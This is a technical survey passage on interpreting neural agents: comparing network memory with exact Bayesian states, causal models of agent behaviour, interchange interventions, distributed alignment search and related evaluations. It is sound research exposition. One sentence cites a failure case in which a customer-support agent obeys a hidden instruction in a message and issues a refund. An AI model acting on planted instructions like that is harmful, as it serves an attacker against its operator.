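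The structural scores are less uniform. The table gives medians over the ten runs for five of the tasks, with the untrained network's score before the slash and the trained network's after it. Lower scores are better.

| Task | $D_s$, network to exact | $D_o$, network to exact | $D_s$, exact to network | $D_o$, exact to network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, all biases equally likely | 0.343 / 0.031 | 0.162 / 0.0006 | 0.209 / 0.015 | 0.152 / 0.030 |
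| Coin, usually tails | 0.445 / 0.023 | 0.419 / 0.0002 | 0.326 / 0.010 | 0.289 / 0.156 |
| Bandit, win or lose | 0.036 / 0.023 | 0.114 / 0.002 | 0.061 / 0.021 | 0.045 / 0.104 |
| Bandit, one machine usually better | 0.028 / 0.040 | 0.150 / 0.004 | 0.051 / 0.095 | 0.005 / 0.008 |
| Bandit, Gaussian payouts | 0.061 / 0.038 | 0.419 / 0.011 | 0.052 / 0.018 | 0.438 / 0.430 |

After training, the exact solution simulated the networks well, but this direction adds less evidence than it seems to. Its $D_s$ is the error of a nonlinear probe that decodes the Bayesian state from the network. If the probe works, the outputs computed from the decoded state are Bayes-optimal, and the network's outputs were already known to match those, so $D_o$ is almost certain to be low.

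The test in the opposite direction is harder to pass, and the networks often failed it. On the coin that usually lands tails, implanting mapped Bayesian states left an output error of 0.156, more than half that of an untrained network. With Gaussian payouts, the implants removed essentially all the benefit of training. Mikulik and colleagues think this happens because the networks' states are not minimal, meaning they hold more information than the task needs, such as the order of the flips. The training loss does not reward a network for discarding this extra information.

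The method itself may account for some of the failure. Setting the minor components to their averages removes any information in them that the output layer uses, even if φ is perfect. $D_s$ covers only the leading components, which may be why it can be as low as 0.010 on a task with a large output error.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), reviewers raised further doubts. One could not tell how much of the structural result came from the flexible map, a concern that later proofs about such maps strengthened. Another thought the failed direction might reflect accidental patterns learned from the training data, in which case the match in behaviour might not hold on new kinds of tasks. A third questioned the bandit comparisons because the trained network had generated the input sequences. The meta-reviewer recommended acceptance but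 doubted the significance of results on tasks simple enough to solve exactly, a limit that is hard to avoid because the comparison needs an exact solution.

### Memory before training

In the bandit tasks, a map could recover the Bayesian state from an untrained network about as well as from a trained one, even though the untrained network had random weights and had learned nothing about slot machines. On the task where one machine is usually better, the map from the untrained network was slightly more accurate (an error of 0.028, against 0.040 for the trained network).

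Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect". A large recurrent network with random weights tends to send each input history to a different state, so the state is effectively a scrambled record of all the inputs so far. The toy update $s/2 + x$ does the same thing with coin flips. It involves no learning and doesn't count heads, but anyone who knows the rule can recover the flips from the final number and then count the heads. A map from that number to the head count would therefore be doing the counting itself.

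Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, found the same effect with linear maps, which can compute far less themselves. They trained recurrent networks to predict rewards in tasks modelled on experiments with mice, where an odour usually precedes a drink but the animal can't be sure which phase of the trial it is in. A linear readout of the trained networks explained 61% and 67% of the variance in the exact beliefs on two versions of the task, compared with 38% and 41% for untrained networks. The untrained networks' scores rose with network size. A probe's score therefore means little without comparison to the score on an untrained network of the same size, and this also applies to the beliefs that others have since decoded from transformers.

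The trained and untrained networks differed more clearly in how their state changed over time. On this task, a belief should take longer to return to its resting value after an odour than after a reward. Hennig and colleagues found this pattern in every trained 50-unit network they tested, but not in the untrained ones.

Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call the underlying mistake the readout fallacy. Given a powerful enough probe, a network that only copied its inputs would pass any decoding test, as would the lookup network with its stored history. Kalburge and Lengyel propose a second probe, trained to reconstruct the inputs. If it succeeds, the network has not compressed them into a belief. They applied both probes to networks trained to combine noisy cues, to add two hidden quantities, or to track a moving quantity from noisy measurements. None of these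 networks developed a minimal code for the posterior, although earlier work had described them as representing probabilities.

Minimality is a demanding standard, and Kalburge and Lengyel allow for a weaker kind of probabilistic representation, in which the posterior is easy to read out linearly but other information is stored elsewhere in the state. A network might store the order of the flips and still base every prediction on a count. Decoding cannot show whether the predictions depend only on the count, so researchers have to intervene on the network.

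### Agents trained to predict their observations

Networks may keep unneeded information because training never penalises it, so a different training signal might produce a more Bayesian memory. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) tested this with the same simulation method in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*. They compared two agents, each with a recurrent layer of 256 units, a bottleneck of 4 to 16 numbers, and a small network that chooses actions from the bottleneck. One agent learned from reward alone. In the other, the recurrent layer and bottleneck learned to predict the next observation and reward, with a KL penalty on how far each new belief moved from the previous one. In that agent, reward trained only the action-choosing network.

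Kuo and colleagues used six kinds of task. The simplest was a win-or-lose bandit with 40 steps per episode, and the second was a bandit whose reward probabilities changed over time. In the Tiger task, an agent chooses between two doors. It gains 10 points if it finds the treasure and loses 100 if it finds the tiger. It can first give up a point to listen for the tiger, and it hears correctly 80% or 70% of the time. The exact belief is a single probability, and at 80% accuracy each listen shifts its log-odds by 1.39, the same amount as a test result in the infection example. In another version, the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 at each step, so a belief of 0.8 falls to 0.74 after one step if the agent hears nothing new. An "oracle" bandit has ten ordinary arms and an eleventh whose small reward reveals which of the ten is best. In the last task, a cart must find a hidden goal from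 noisy rewards.

The researchers generated the comparison runs with the exact solution instead of the trained agent, which answers one of the reviewers' objections. The scores below are state dissimilarities for the bottleneck, in hundredths, with the reward-only agent's score before the slash and the predictive agent's after it.

| Task | Agent to exact | Exact to agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 5.41 / 1.77 | 5.38 / 0.81 |
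| Changing bandit, identical arms | 0.19 / 0.21 | 2.38 / 1.09 |
| Changing bandit, unequal rewards | 0.34 / 0.93 | 3.49 / 1.45 |
| Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.08 / 0.31 | 8.04 / 2.92 |
| Tiger, 70% accuracy | 0.09 / 0.30 | 4.51 / 2.97 |
| Moving tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.04 / 0.10 | 6.27 / 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 / 0.08 | 51.29 / 2.33 |
| Cart with hidden goal | 2.35 / 0.24 | 30.51 / 13.16 |

The predictive agent has the lower score on every task in the exact-to-agent column. Both agents earned near-optimal rewards on the first bandit, so the test detected a difference there that their behaviour did not show. The reward-only agent scored better on five of the eight tasks in the other column, which measures decoding, so a researcher using only a probe would have ranked the agents in the wrong order on those five.

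The size of the gaps should be interpreted with some caution, because a squared error in an agent's activations depends on their scale, and Kuo and colleagues' description of the procedure does not mention the rescaling that Mikulik and colleagues used. The oracle bandit also differs from the other tasks because the reward-only agent never mastered it. The agent learned to pull the eleventh arm first but then failed to use the information this gave it consistently.

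The improvement was confined to the bottleneck. In the recurrent layer, exact-to-agent scores stayed high for both agents, and on the first bandit the predictive agent scored worse than the reward-only agent (21.37 against 11.43). The predictive agent's memory still held much more than the belief, and the bottleneck filtered out the rest. A narrow layer alone wasn't enough, since the reward-only agent had one of the same size. The KL penalty also mattered on some tasks. Without it, the output error after implanting exact beliefs in the oracle bandit rose from 0.03 to 0.59. But that penalty treats each belief as the starting point for the next, as Bayesian updating does, so the designers had built part of the Bayesian solution into the agent. The experiment shows that such a design can work, but it is weaker evidence about what ordinary training produces.

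The predictive agents also did better in new conditions. After training on the moving tiger at 70% accuracy, they scored −15.9 on average at 80% accuracy without further training, while the reward-only agents scored −25.6. They adapted faster when the best arm of the oracle bandit moved to a part of the range they had not seen in training. Kuo and colleagues attribute these results to the predictive agents' more Bayesian bottleneck. But the two kinds of agent learned from different signals, and predicting observations could improve transfer for other reasons.

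## Causal models of an agent's behaviour, 2021

Comparing a network's memory with an exact Bayesian solution requires access to the memory and a task that has such a solution, and someone assessing another team's agent may have neither. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind technical report that came out in 2021, treats agents as black boxes. Its surrogate models have two or three main variables, such as where the reward was and which way the agent turned, and none that refer to the network. The tests change the agent's surroundings rather than its activations.

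### Tables estimated from simulated runs

The agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to shape behaviour. They moved around small two-dimensional grid worlds where they could push objects and pick up reward pills. Chance affects both the agents and the worlds, but a computer program draws its chance events from a random seed. If $w$ is the state of the world, $o$ the agent's observation, $m$ its memory, $a$ its action and $\omega$ the seed, then

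$$w_t = W(w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \omega) \qquad o_t = O(w_t, \omega) \qquad m_t = M(m_{t-1}, o_t, \omega) \qquad a_t = A(m_t, \omega)$$

These equations form a structural causal model in which the seed determines the whole run. An analyst can therefore rewind a run, move the reward or the agent, and continue with the same seed.

This full model is no easier to understand than the agent, so the analyst writes a much smaller one. After watching the agent in a few test environments, the analyst chooses the variables, draws the arrows between them, and estimates the probability tables from simulated runs. The analyst uses software to query the model and can check the answers by making the queried changes in the simulator.

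Déletang and colleagues start each table from a flat Dirichlet prior, which treats every possible set of probabilities as equally likely before any runs. In effect, this adds one imaginary run for each outcome. If an outcome is one of $k$ possibilities and occurred $n$ times in $N$ runs, its estimated probability is

$$\frac{n + 1}{N + k}$$

An agent that turns left in all 250 runs therefore gets an estimated probability of 251/252, or 0.996, for turning left, a number that recurs throughout the results. If a situation never came up in the runs and has two possible outcomes, each gets 0.5 from the prior alone, so that value carries no information about the agent.

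### A maze with two kinds of floor

The clearest case is a T-shaped maze with a floor of either grass or sand and a reward pill at one end of the crossbar. The episode ends when the agent reaches either end. Déletang and colleagues trained agent A only on mazes where each floor type had its own fixed pill position, and agent B on all four combinations. They then put each agent in mazes with the same pairing of floor and pill as in agent A's training, moved the pill to the other end in a random half of the runs, and recorded where the agent went. They changed the floor in separate interventions. The estimates use 1,000 runs.

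| Probability that the agent goes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| left, when the pill is seen on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| right, when the pill is seen on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| left, when the analyst puts the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| right, when the analyst puts the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| left, when the analyst makes the floor grass | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| right, when the analyst makes the floor sand | 0.987 | 0.497 |

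To an observer both agents look nearly perfect. But agent A goes left on grass and right on sand, and finds the pill only about half the time once its position no longer depends on the floor. (The report's description of agent A's training pairs the floors with the opposite sides, which makes no difference to the argument.)

In the causal graph, the floor and the pill's location both have arrows into the end the agent reaches, and a hidden common cause makes floor and pill agree. Let $q_g$ and $q_s$ be the probabilities that the agent goes left on grass and on sand when the pill is on the left. For an observer who sees the pill on the left, the probability that the agent goes left is

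$$q_g\,P(\text{grass} \mid \text{pill on left}) + q_s\,P(\text{sand} \mid \text{pill on left})$$

If the analyst sets the pill's location, it no longer carries information about the floor, and each floor counts with its overall probability. This is the adjustment formula:

$$P(\text{goes left} \mid do(\text{pill on left})) = q_g\,P(\text{grass}) + q_s\,P(\text{sand})$$

Agent A goes left with probability 0.996 on grass and about 0.013 on sand, almost regardless of where the pill is. In the matched mazes, a pill on the left means the floor is grass, so the first formula gives 0.996. If 53% of the mazes have grass, the second gives 0.53 × 0.996 + 0.47 × 0.013 ≈ 0.53, close to the reported 0.536. Agent B goes to the pill on either floor, so the proportion of grass mazes doesn't matter and both formulas give 0.996.

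The formula can't replace the experiment here because it requires the probability that the agent goes left on sand when the pill is on the left, and the matched mazes never combine sand with a pill on the left. An analyst who only watched the agents would have to use the prior's 0.5 for that probability. The formula would then give about 0.75 for both agents, which is wrong in both cases.

### An agent that stores its memory in the world

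Agents can also pass a memory test without using internal memory. In another T-shaped maze, a tile at the start shows which end holds the reward, grass for left and sand for right. The agent sees only one tile in each direction, so the cue is out of sight when it has to turn. Déletang and colleagues compared agent a, which has an LSTM layer, with agent b, which has no memory layer and chooses each action from what it currently sees. Agent b reached the correct end with probability 0.990 after grass and 0.977 after sand.

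The researchers suspected that an agent might be walking along the wall on the correct side of the wide corridor and using its position to decide where to turn. Near the end of the corridor, they pushed each agent to the opposite wall. Agent a crossed back and reached the correct end with probability 0.996 after either cue, grass or sand. For agent b, the probability fell to 0.107 after grass and 0.004 after sand. The cue affects agent b's final choice almost entirely through the agent's position, while agent a's causal graph also has a direct arrow from cue to choice.

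A probe might well have missed this difference. Agent b can see the wall beside it, so its activations halfway down the corridor probably reveal the cue even though it remembers nothing.

### Moved rewards, keys and gates

Whether an agent appears to generalise depends on which situations the analyst tests. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent to collect a reward from anywhere in a square room, and another with the reward always in the southern quarter. With the reward in the south, the agents' success rates were 0.988 and 0.965. When the reward was elsewhere, the first agent's rate stayed above 0.98, while the second's was 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. The researchers attribute the decline to distance from the south, although this doesn't explain the gap between east and west.

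In the key-door case, the reward is behind a door that is sometimes closed, and the agent can open it by first collecting a key. Agent B takes the key almost every time. Agent A takes it with probability 0.998 when the door is closed and 0.513 when it is open. The key seems useless if one only watches agent A, which gets the reward with probability 0.974 when it takes the key and 0.989 when it doesn't. This happens because agent A rarely leaves the key when the door is closed. If the analyst sets whether agent A has the key, it gets the reward with probability 0.979 with the key and 0.497 without it.

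To isolate the path from door to key to reward, Déletang and colleagues multiply the effects along it. With D for the door, K for the key and R for getting the reward,

$$f(d) = \sum_k P(R = 1 \mid do(K = k))\,P(K = k \mid do(D = d))$$

For agent A and an open door this is 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 = 0.744, compared with 0.978 for a closed door. The difference is 0.234 for agent A and 0.001 for agent B, so only agent A's decision to take the key responds to the door. The size of the difference is harder to interpret, because agent A's actual success rate with an open door is 0.995, not 0.744. The 0.497 is an average over open and closed doors, although leaving the key does not reduce success when the door is open.

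Déletang and colleagues also estimated what an unknown agent would have done in a different situation. Two rooms each contain a red and a green pill, and one of their gates opens at random. The analyst sees the agent take the red pill and wants to know which it would have taken if the other gate had opened. Because the analyst can't rerun the agent, the researchers trained a red-loving and a green-loving agent and assumed the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either type. Each trained agent takes its favourite colour with probability 0.996. After the agent takes one red pill, the probability that it is red-loving is also 0.996, so the probability that it would have taken red behind the other gate is 0.996² + 0.004² = 0.992.

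This answer depends heavily on the assumed population. Suppose the population also contained agents that take red behind the gate that opened and green behind the other, and that all three types were equally likely. The same observation would fit these agents and the red-loving ones equally well, and the answer would drop to about 0.5. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can answer such a question meaningfully without a suitable reference population.

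Knowing an agent's behaviour exactly may not be enough to answer counterfactual questions about it. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, point out that several structural causal models can match the same observations but disagree about counterfactuals. Suppose an agent takes red half the time behind either gate, and has just taken red behind one of them. If it tosses one coin to choose a colour before the gate opens, it would also have taken red behind the other gate. If it has a separate coin for each gate, the chance of that is only 0.5. Triantafyllou and colleagues need extra assumptions about the random noise to settle such questions.

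### Which agent leads?

The analyst may not know the graph in advance. In the mimic case, a blue and a red agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One of them, the leader, chooses at random, and the other tries to match it. If B and R are the agents' steps, their joint distribution can be written in two ways:

$$P(B, R) = P(B)\,P(R \mid B) = P(R)\,P(B \mid R)$$

The first product describes a world where blue leads, and the second describes a world where red leads. Both assign the same probability to every observation, so the belief that blue leads stays at 0.5 however long the analyst watches.

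Déletang and colleagues broke the tie by forcing red to step left. If blue leads, red's step has no influence on it, and blue goes left with probability 0.5. If red leads, blue goes left with probability $m$, the rate at which the imitator matches the leader. The two hypotheses start out equally likely, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{blue leads} \mid do(R = l), B = l) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + m} \qquad P(\text{blue leads} \mid do(R = l), B = r) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + (1 - m)}$$

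The reported values are 0.361 if blue also goes left and 0.823 if it goes right. Solving for $m$ gives 0.885 and 0.892 respectively, so the imitator matches about 89% of the time. According to the report, the imitator takes a random action 10% of the time. If a random action were left or right with equal probability, the imitator would match 95% of the time and the beliefs would be 0.345 and 0.909. The reported values are closer to those for an imitator that steps the wrong way about one time in ten.

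A mismatch is much stronger evidence than a match. Each match multiplies the odds that blue leads by 0.5/0.89 (0.56), and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.5/0.11 (about 4.5). After ten independent pushes with nine matches, the probability that blue leads is about 0.025. With five matches and five mismatches, it is 0.99.

These beliefs cover only the two graphs the analyst wrote down. If neither agent led and both followed a hidden signal, forcing red would leave blue's step at 50–50, as it does when blue leads. To tell these two cases apart, the analyst would have to force blue as well and see whether red followed.

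*Discovering Agents* (2022) turns this kind of experiment into a general algorithm. Someone must first provide a list of variables. For every ordered pair of them, the algorithm changes the first while holding all the rest fixed, and draws an arrow from the first to the second if the second's distribution changes. With ten yes-or-no variables there are 90 such pairs, each with up to 256 settings of the other eight variables to try.

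### What the analyst has to supply

Choosing the variables is the hardest part of the method. Moving the pill showed that something else was guiding agent A, but the analyst had to think of the floor, which is easy to notice in a small grid world. Déletang and colleagues say the work can be very labour-intensive, and they don't know how to automate it. In most of their cases, they had also trained the agents to differ in exactly the respect they then tested. The results show that the calculations give the right answer when the model includes the right variable, but finding that variable in an unfamiliar agent is harder.

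The report gives no confidence intervals, which matter most for situations that rarely arise. In the key-door case, agent B leaves the key in fewer than 1% of runs. Its reported success rate without the key, 0.334, therefore depends on very few runs, unless the researchers also forced it to leave the key.

The method also doesn't examine the network's internals. No change to their surroundings could distinguish the counter from the lookup network in the infection example. Pushing agent a showed that it remembered the cue internally, but not where or in what form. Déletang and colleagues note that analysts could also intervene on an agent's internal state, but did not do so themselves in any of the six cases.

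### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

Déletang and colleagues expected their method to work on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and thought the greater difficulty would be finding suitable hypotheses and interventions. Some later researchers started with a very small graph. Dettki (2025), in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, tested more than 20 language models with short descriptions of two independent causes of one effect, $C_1 \to E \leftarrow C_2$. Each model answered 11 kinds of question about how likely a cause or the effect was. The descriptions contained no numbers, so there were no correct answers. Dettki instead estimated what each model seemed to assume by fitting a Bayesian network in which the effect is absent with probability

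$$(1 - m_1)^{C_1}\,(1 - m_2)^{C_2}\,(1 - b)$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are 1 when the corresponding cause is present and 0 when it is absent, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the strengths of the causes, and the leak $b$ is the probability of the effect when both causes are absent. Suppose $b$ is 0.05, both strengths are 0.9, and each cause is present half the time. If the effect occurs without $C_2$, the probability of $C_1$ is 0.95. If $C_2$ is present, that probability falls to 0.52, because $C_2$ already explains the effect. This "explaining away" lowered people's estimates by only 0.09, and the drop was larger in 24 of 30 language models.

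To test the fit, Dettki predicted the answers to each question from a network fitted to the other ten. The median $R^2$, the share of variance predicted, was 0.933. It rose to 0.941 when the models reasoned step by step before answering, and the lowest $R^2$ rose from 0.277 to 0.692. Dettki, Wu and Rehder found that irrelevant text in the descriptions made the fit worse (*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, 2026). But the descriptions state the causal graph in words, so a good fit mainly shows that a model's answers are consistent with the description it was given.

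A model can also mispredict its own behaviour. In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) had GPT-4 play people in scenes such as bargaining over a mug, and fitted structural causal models to the outcomes. When they asked GPT-4 to predict the fitted effects, it usually got the direction right, but its estimates averaged 13.2 times the measured size.

When many agents interact, the causal graph itself is unknown. *CAMO* (Yu, Guo et al., 2026) used language models to propose variables and arrows for simulations populated by other language models. When statistics left an arrow's direction open, it ran pairs of simulations that differed only in the suspected cause. On a simulated delivery platform with a known graph, the best version of CAMO found every arrow and added one false one. PC, a standard method that uses only observations, reversed five arrows, missed three and added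 fifteen. Background knowledge improved CAMO's accuracy more than the paired runs did. A version using GPT-5 mini made 5 errors in the graph, compared with 10 without the paired runs and 23 without the steps that turn background texts into hypotheses.

Other researchers write a single agent's run as a structural causal model. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) uses such a model to link the user's prompt, the agent's actions, the environment's feedback and the final report, and to generate the report that a different prompt would have produced. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) tries to find the step that caused a failure, such as a customer-support agent obeying a hidden instruction in a message and issuing a refund. Shah's program can redraw or force an action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model. It then runs the agent forward many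 times and compares the outcomes.

Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so a harmless early step can appear responsible for a later mistake. Shah therefore assigns the blame to the latest step at which a redraw still changes the outcome. When a failure needs two separate mistakes, the program splits the blame between them. In an artificial example where two steps should each have received 0.455, it assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and about 0 to an irrelevant step. All of Shah's tests against a known answer used artificial models of this kind.

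*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows how serious the problem with redrawing can be. Its example has four steps, each with the value 0 or 1. The first and third have no effect on the outcome. The second is a coin toss, the fourth copies it with probability 0.9, and the outcome is the average of the second and fourth. When both are 1, the outcome is 1. Redrawing from the irrelevant first step onward then lowers the outcome by 0.5 on average, the same amount as redrawing from the decisive second step onward.

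Mahale's remedy is to reuse the original run's random numbers for all later steps, much as Déletang and colleagues' simulator keeps its seed. The first step's effect is then exactly 0, and the second's is still −0.5. Reusing random numbers is harder with commercial language models because, as Shah notes, they can give different outputs even on settings meant to remove randomness. The method can also hide a real cause. In the one run in ten where the fourth step reverses the second, the outcome is 0.5 whichever value the second step takes, so the second step's measured effect is 0 even though it directly influences the outcome. Mahale also planned an experiment on a live agent but had no suitable system to run it on.

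## Swapping internal states to test a causal model, since 2021

Déletang and colleagues tested their causal models by changing an agent's surroundings. Researchers can run the same kind of experiment inside a network by overwriting its activations. A surrogate is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree whenever matching changes are made to both.

### The same change in two models

Write $N$ for the network, $C$ for the surrogate, and $\tau$ for the map that translates the network's inputs, activations and outputs into values of the surrogate's variables. Then $C$ is a causal abstraction of $N$ if, for every input $x$ and every setting $a$ of the mapped activations,

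$$\tau\big(N_{do(a)}(x)\big) = C_{do(\tau(a))}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

On the left, the researcher changes the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the input and the change, then runs the surrogate.

*Causal Abstraction*, whose journal version appeared in 2025, traces this definition to two earlier works. In 2017 Rubenstein and colleagues worked out when two causal models with different amounts of detail can describe the same system. In 2019 Beckers and Halpern introduced a stricter version, in which the variables of the simpler model correspond to non-overlapping groups of variables in the detailed one. Some detailed variables may belong to no group, since a surrogate can leave things out.

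Stanford AI Lab illustrates the test with a small network that adds three numbers without error. Suppose a researcher thinks the network adds the first two numbers, stores the partial sum in a hidden neuron called L3, and then adds the third number. In the surrogate, the input [1, 3, 5] gives a partial sum of 4 and an output of 9, while [4, 5, 6] gives a partial sum of 9 and an output of 15. Running the surrogate on [1, 3, 5] with the partial sum from [4, 5, 6] gives 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then runs the network on [1, 3, 5], replaces the activation of L3 with its value on [4, 5, 6], and checks whether the output is also 14.

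This swap is the interchange intervention from the opening section. It replaces an activation in one run, called the base, with an activation from another run, called the source.

If the guess about L3 is wrong, the same swap usually gives a different output. The last column of the table shows how often each network would agree with the surrogate if all the numbers were random digits from 0 to 9.

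| What L3 holds | Output after the swap | Swaps that agree |
|---|---|---|
| First number + second number | 14 | 100% |
| Second number + third number | 12 | 6.7% |
| The whole sum | 15 | 10% |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 | 6.7% |

The last column is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For a location $L$ in the network, a surrogate variable $V$, and $n$ pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$,

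$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b) = C_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\,\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. If every input served as its own source, the swaps would change nothing and the score would be ordinary accuracy. In a task with only two possible outputs, even a useless map can score about 50%, so the score needs a baseline.

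A low score lets researchers reject only the combination of the surrogate and the map. The network might still compute the partial sum but store it in another neuron, so researchers have to search for the right location before they can reject a surrogate.

### Sentence pairs in BERT

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied the test to networks trained to classify whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A program generated the sentences from templates, with many quantifiers, negations and adjectives. It computed the correct labels by working up a tree, comparing corresponding words, then corresponding phrases, then the whole sentences. After training on the task, BERT, an early transformer language model, answered 88.5% of the hardest test set correctly, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM. The researchers wanted to know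 whether BERT did better because it computed the same intermediate relations as the program.

The researchers tested one relation at a time. For example, "every baker eats bread" entails "every angry baker eats bread" because the first subject is broader. In the pair "some angry baker eats bread" and "some baker eats bread", the first subject is narrower. If the researchers replace the first pair's relation with the second pair's, the answer should change from entailment to neutral, because what is true of every angry baker may not be true of every baker.

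For each relation and location, they took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and tried the swap on all one million ordered pairs. They didn't expect perfect agreement, so they looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted answer. The group had to include at least one swap that the surrogate predicted would change the answer. For almost every relation, the surrogate's predictions held on a substantial group of examples in BERT and on a much smaller one in the LSTM. For the relation between the object phrases, the best location was BERT's fourth layer, at the adjective in the first sentence's object.

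Probes for the same relation succeeded at nearly every location the researchers tried, but swaps succeeded at only a few. The trained language model thus showed the same gap as the imaginary lookup network, between the information a network contains and the information it uses. However, Geiger and colleagues selected each group because its swaps worked, so the surrogate explains BERT's answers only within that group.

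### Variables spread over many neurons

Searching neuron by neuron can fail even when the surrogate is right. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2 \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The surrogate has one variable for each input and outputs "true" if both are 1. Suppose the map matches $x_1$ with $h_1$, the base is [0, 1] and the source is [1, 1]. In the surrogate, $x_1$ takes the source's value of 1 and $x_2$ keeps the base's value of 1, so the output is "true". In the network, $h_1$ takes the source's value of 0.60 and $h_2$ keeps the base's value of 0.94. Their sum is 1.54,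 which is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false".

The disagreement comes from the map between the surrogate and the network, not the surrogate itself. The hidden layer holds both inputs, but the weights have rotated them by 20 degrees, so the value of $x_1$ lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which involves both neurons. Swapping only the component along that direction gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". With this new map, every swap agrees with the surrogate.

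Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such directions by training. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activation vectors of the base and the source, and let $R$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length one. The swap replaces the base's components along those directions and leaves the rest alone:

$$h' = h_b + R\,(R^\top h_s - R^\top h_b)$$

DAS adjusts $R$ by gradient descent to minimise

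$$\sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{CE}\big(N_{R \leftarrow N(s)}(b),\; C_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\big)$$

where CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the surrogate's answer after the swap. The network's own weights stay fixed. (Researchers can also use these swaps to train the network until it fits the surrogate, which Stanford AI Lab calls interchange intervention training.) *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the hypothesis behind DAS as a split of the activations into one set of directions for each variable and a remainder that has no effect on behaviour.

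Directions like these break the rule that each variable has its own group of neurons, because a direction can involve every neuron. *Causal Abstraction* extends the definition to cover them and compares them to the digits of a number. Setting the tens digit of 347 to 9 gives 397 and leaves the other digits unchanged, so the digits behave like separate variables even if a computer stores only one number. Similarly, a researcher can rotate the activations, swap one coordinate and rotate them back.

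Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% on two tasks. In one, a small network reads two pairs of objects and reports whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The surrogate has a variable for each pair that records whether its objects are equal. In the other, a language model judges pairs of sentences that differ in one word, and the surrogate's variable records whether one of the differing words entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal".

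The networks scored equally but stored different information. The directions for "dog entails mammal" held the separate identities of the two words, which later layers could use to compute the relation. The directions for equality did not break down into separate objects. A location can therefore get a perfect score for a variable even if it holds only the information needed to compute that variable.

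### A price check in a language model

DAS users have to choose the number of directions $k$ in advance. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) learned this number during training. Their method gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually pushes it toward one of those two values. They used it on Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters.

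Wu and colleagues prompted Alpaca to say yes only if an amount was between two prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca answered correctly about 85% of the time. The researchers wrote four surrogates that all solve the task perfectly, so the surrogates can't be distinguished by their outputs alone.

| Surrogate's internal variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
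| Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the prices | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |
| The two prices together | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Swaps can distinguish between the surrogates because the surrogates predict different answers for the same pair of prompts. Suppose the base asks about $3.50 with limits of $1.30 and $8.55, and the source asks about $7.00 with limits of $6.00 and $9.00. Both answers are yes. Swapping "above the lower price" changes nothing, because it is true in both prompts. Swapping the midpoint inserts $7.50 into the base. The base amount is then $4.00 from the midpoint, which is more than $3.63, half the distance between the base's limits, so the answer should change to no.

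The rotation has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, so it could fit some swaps even for a wrong surrogate. The random rotation is a weak check against this because it wasn't trained. The midpoint surrogate is a better comparison because its rotation was trained the same way and still reached only 0.72. Wu and colleagues also trained rotations at the token just before the amount, where no rotation should work because Alpaca hasn't yet processed the number it has to check. From 2023 on, researchers disputed how much a high score proves after so much fitting.

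### Replacing activations that should be equivalent

Most interchange interventions change one variable to test whether the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces activations throughout the network with others that are equivalent under the surrogate. If the surrogate is right, the output should stay about the same.

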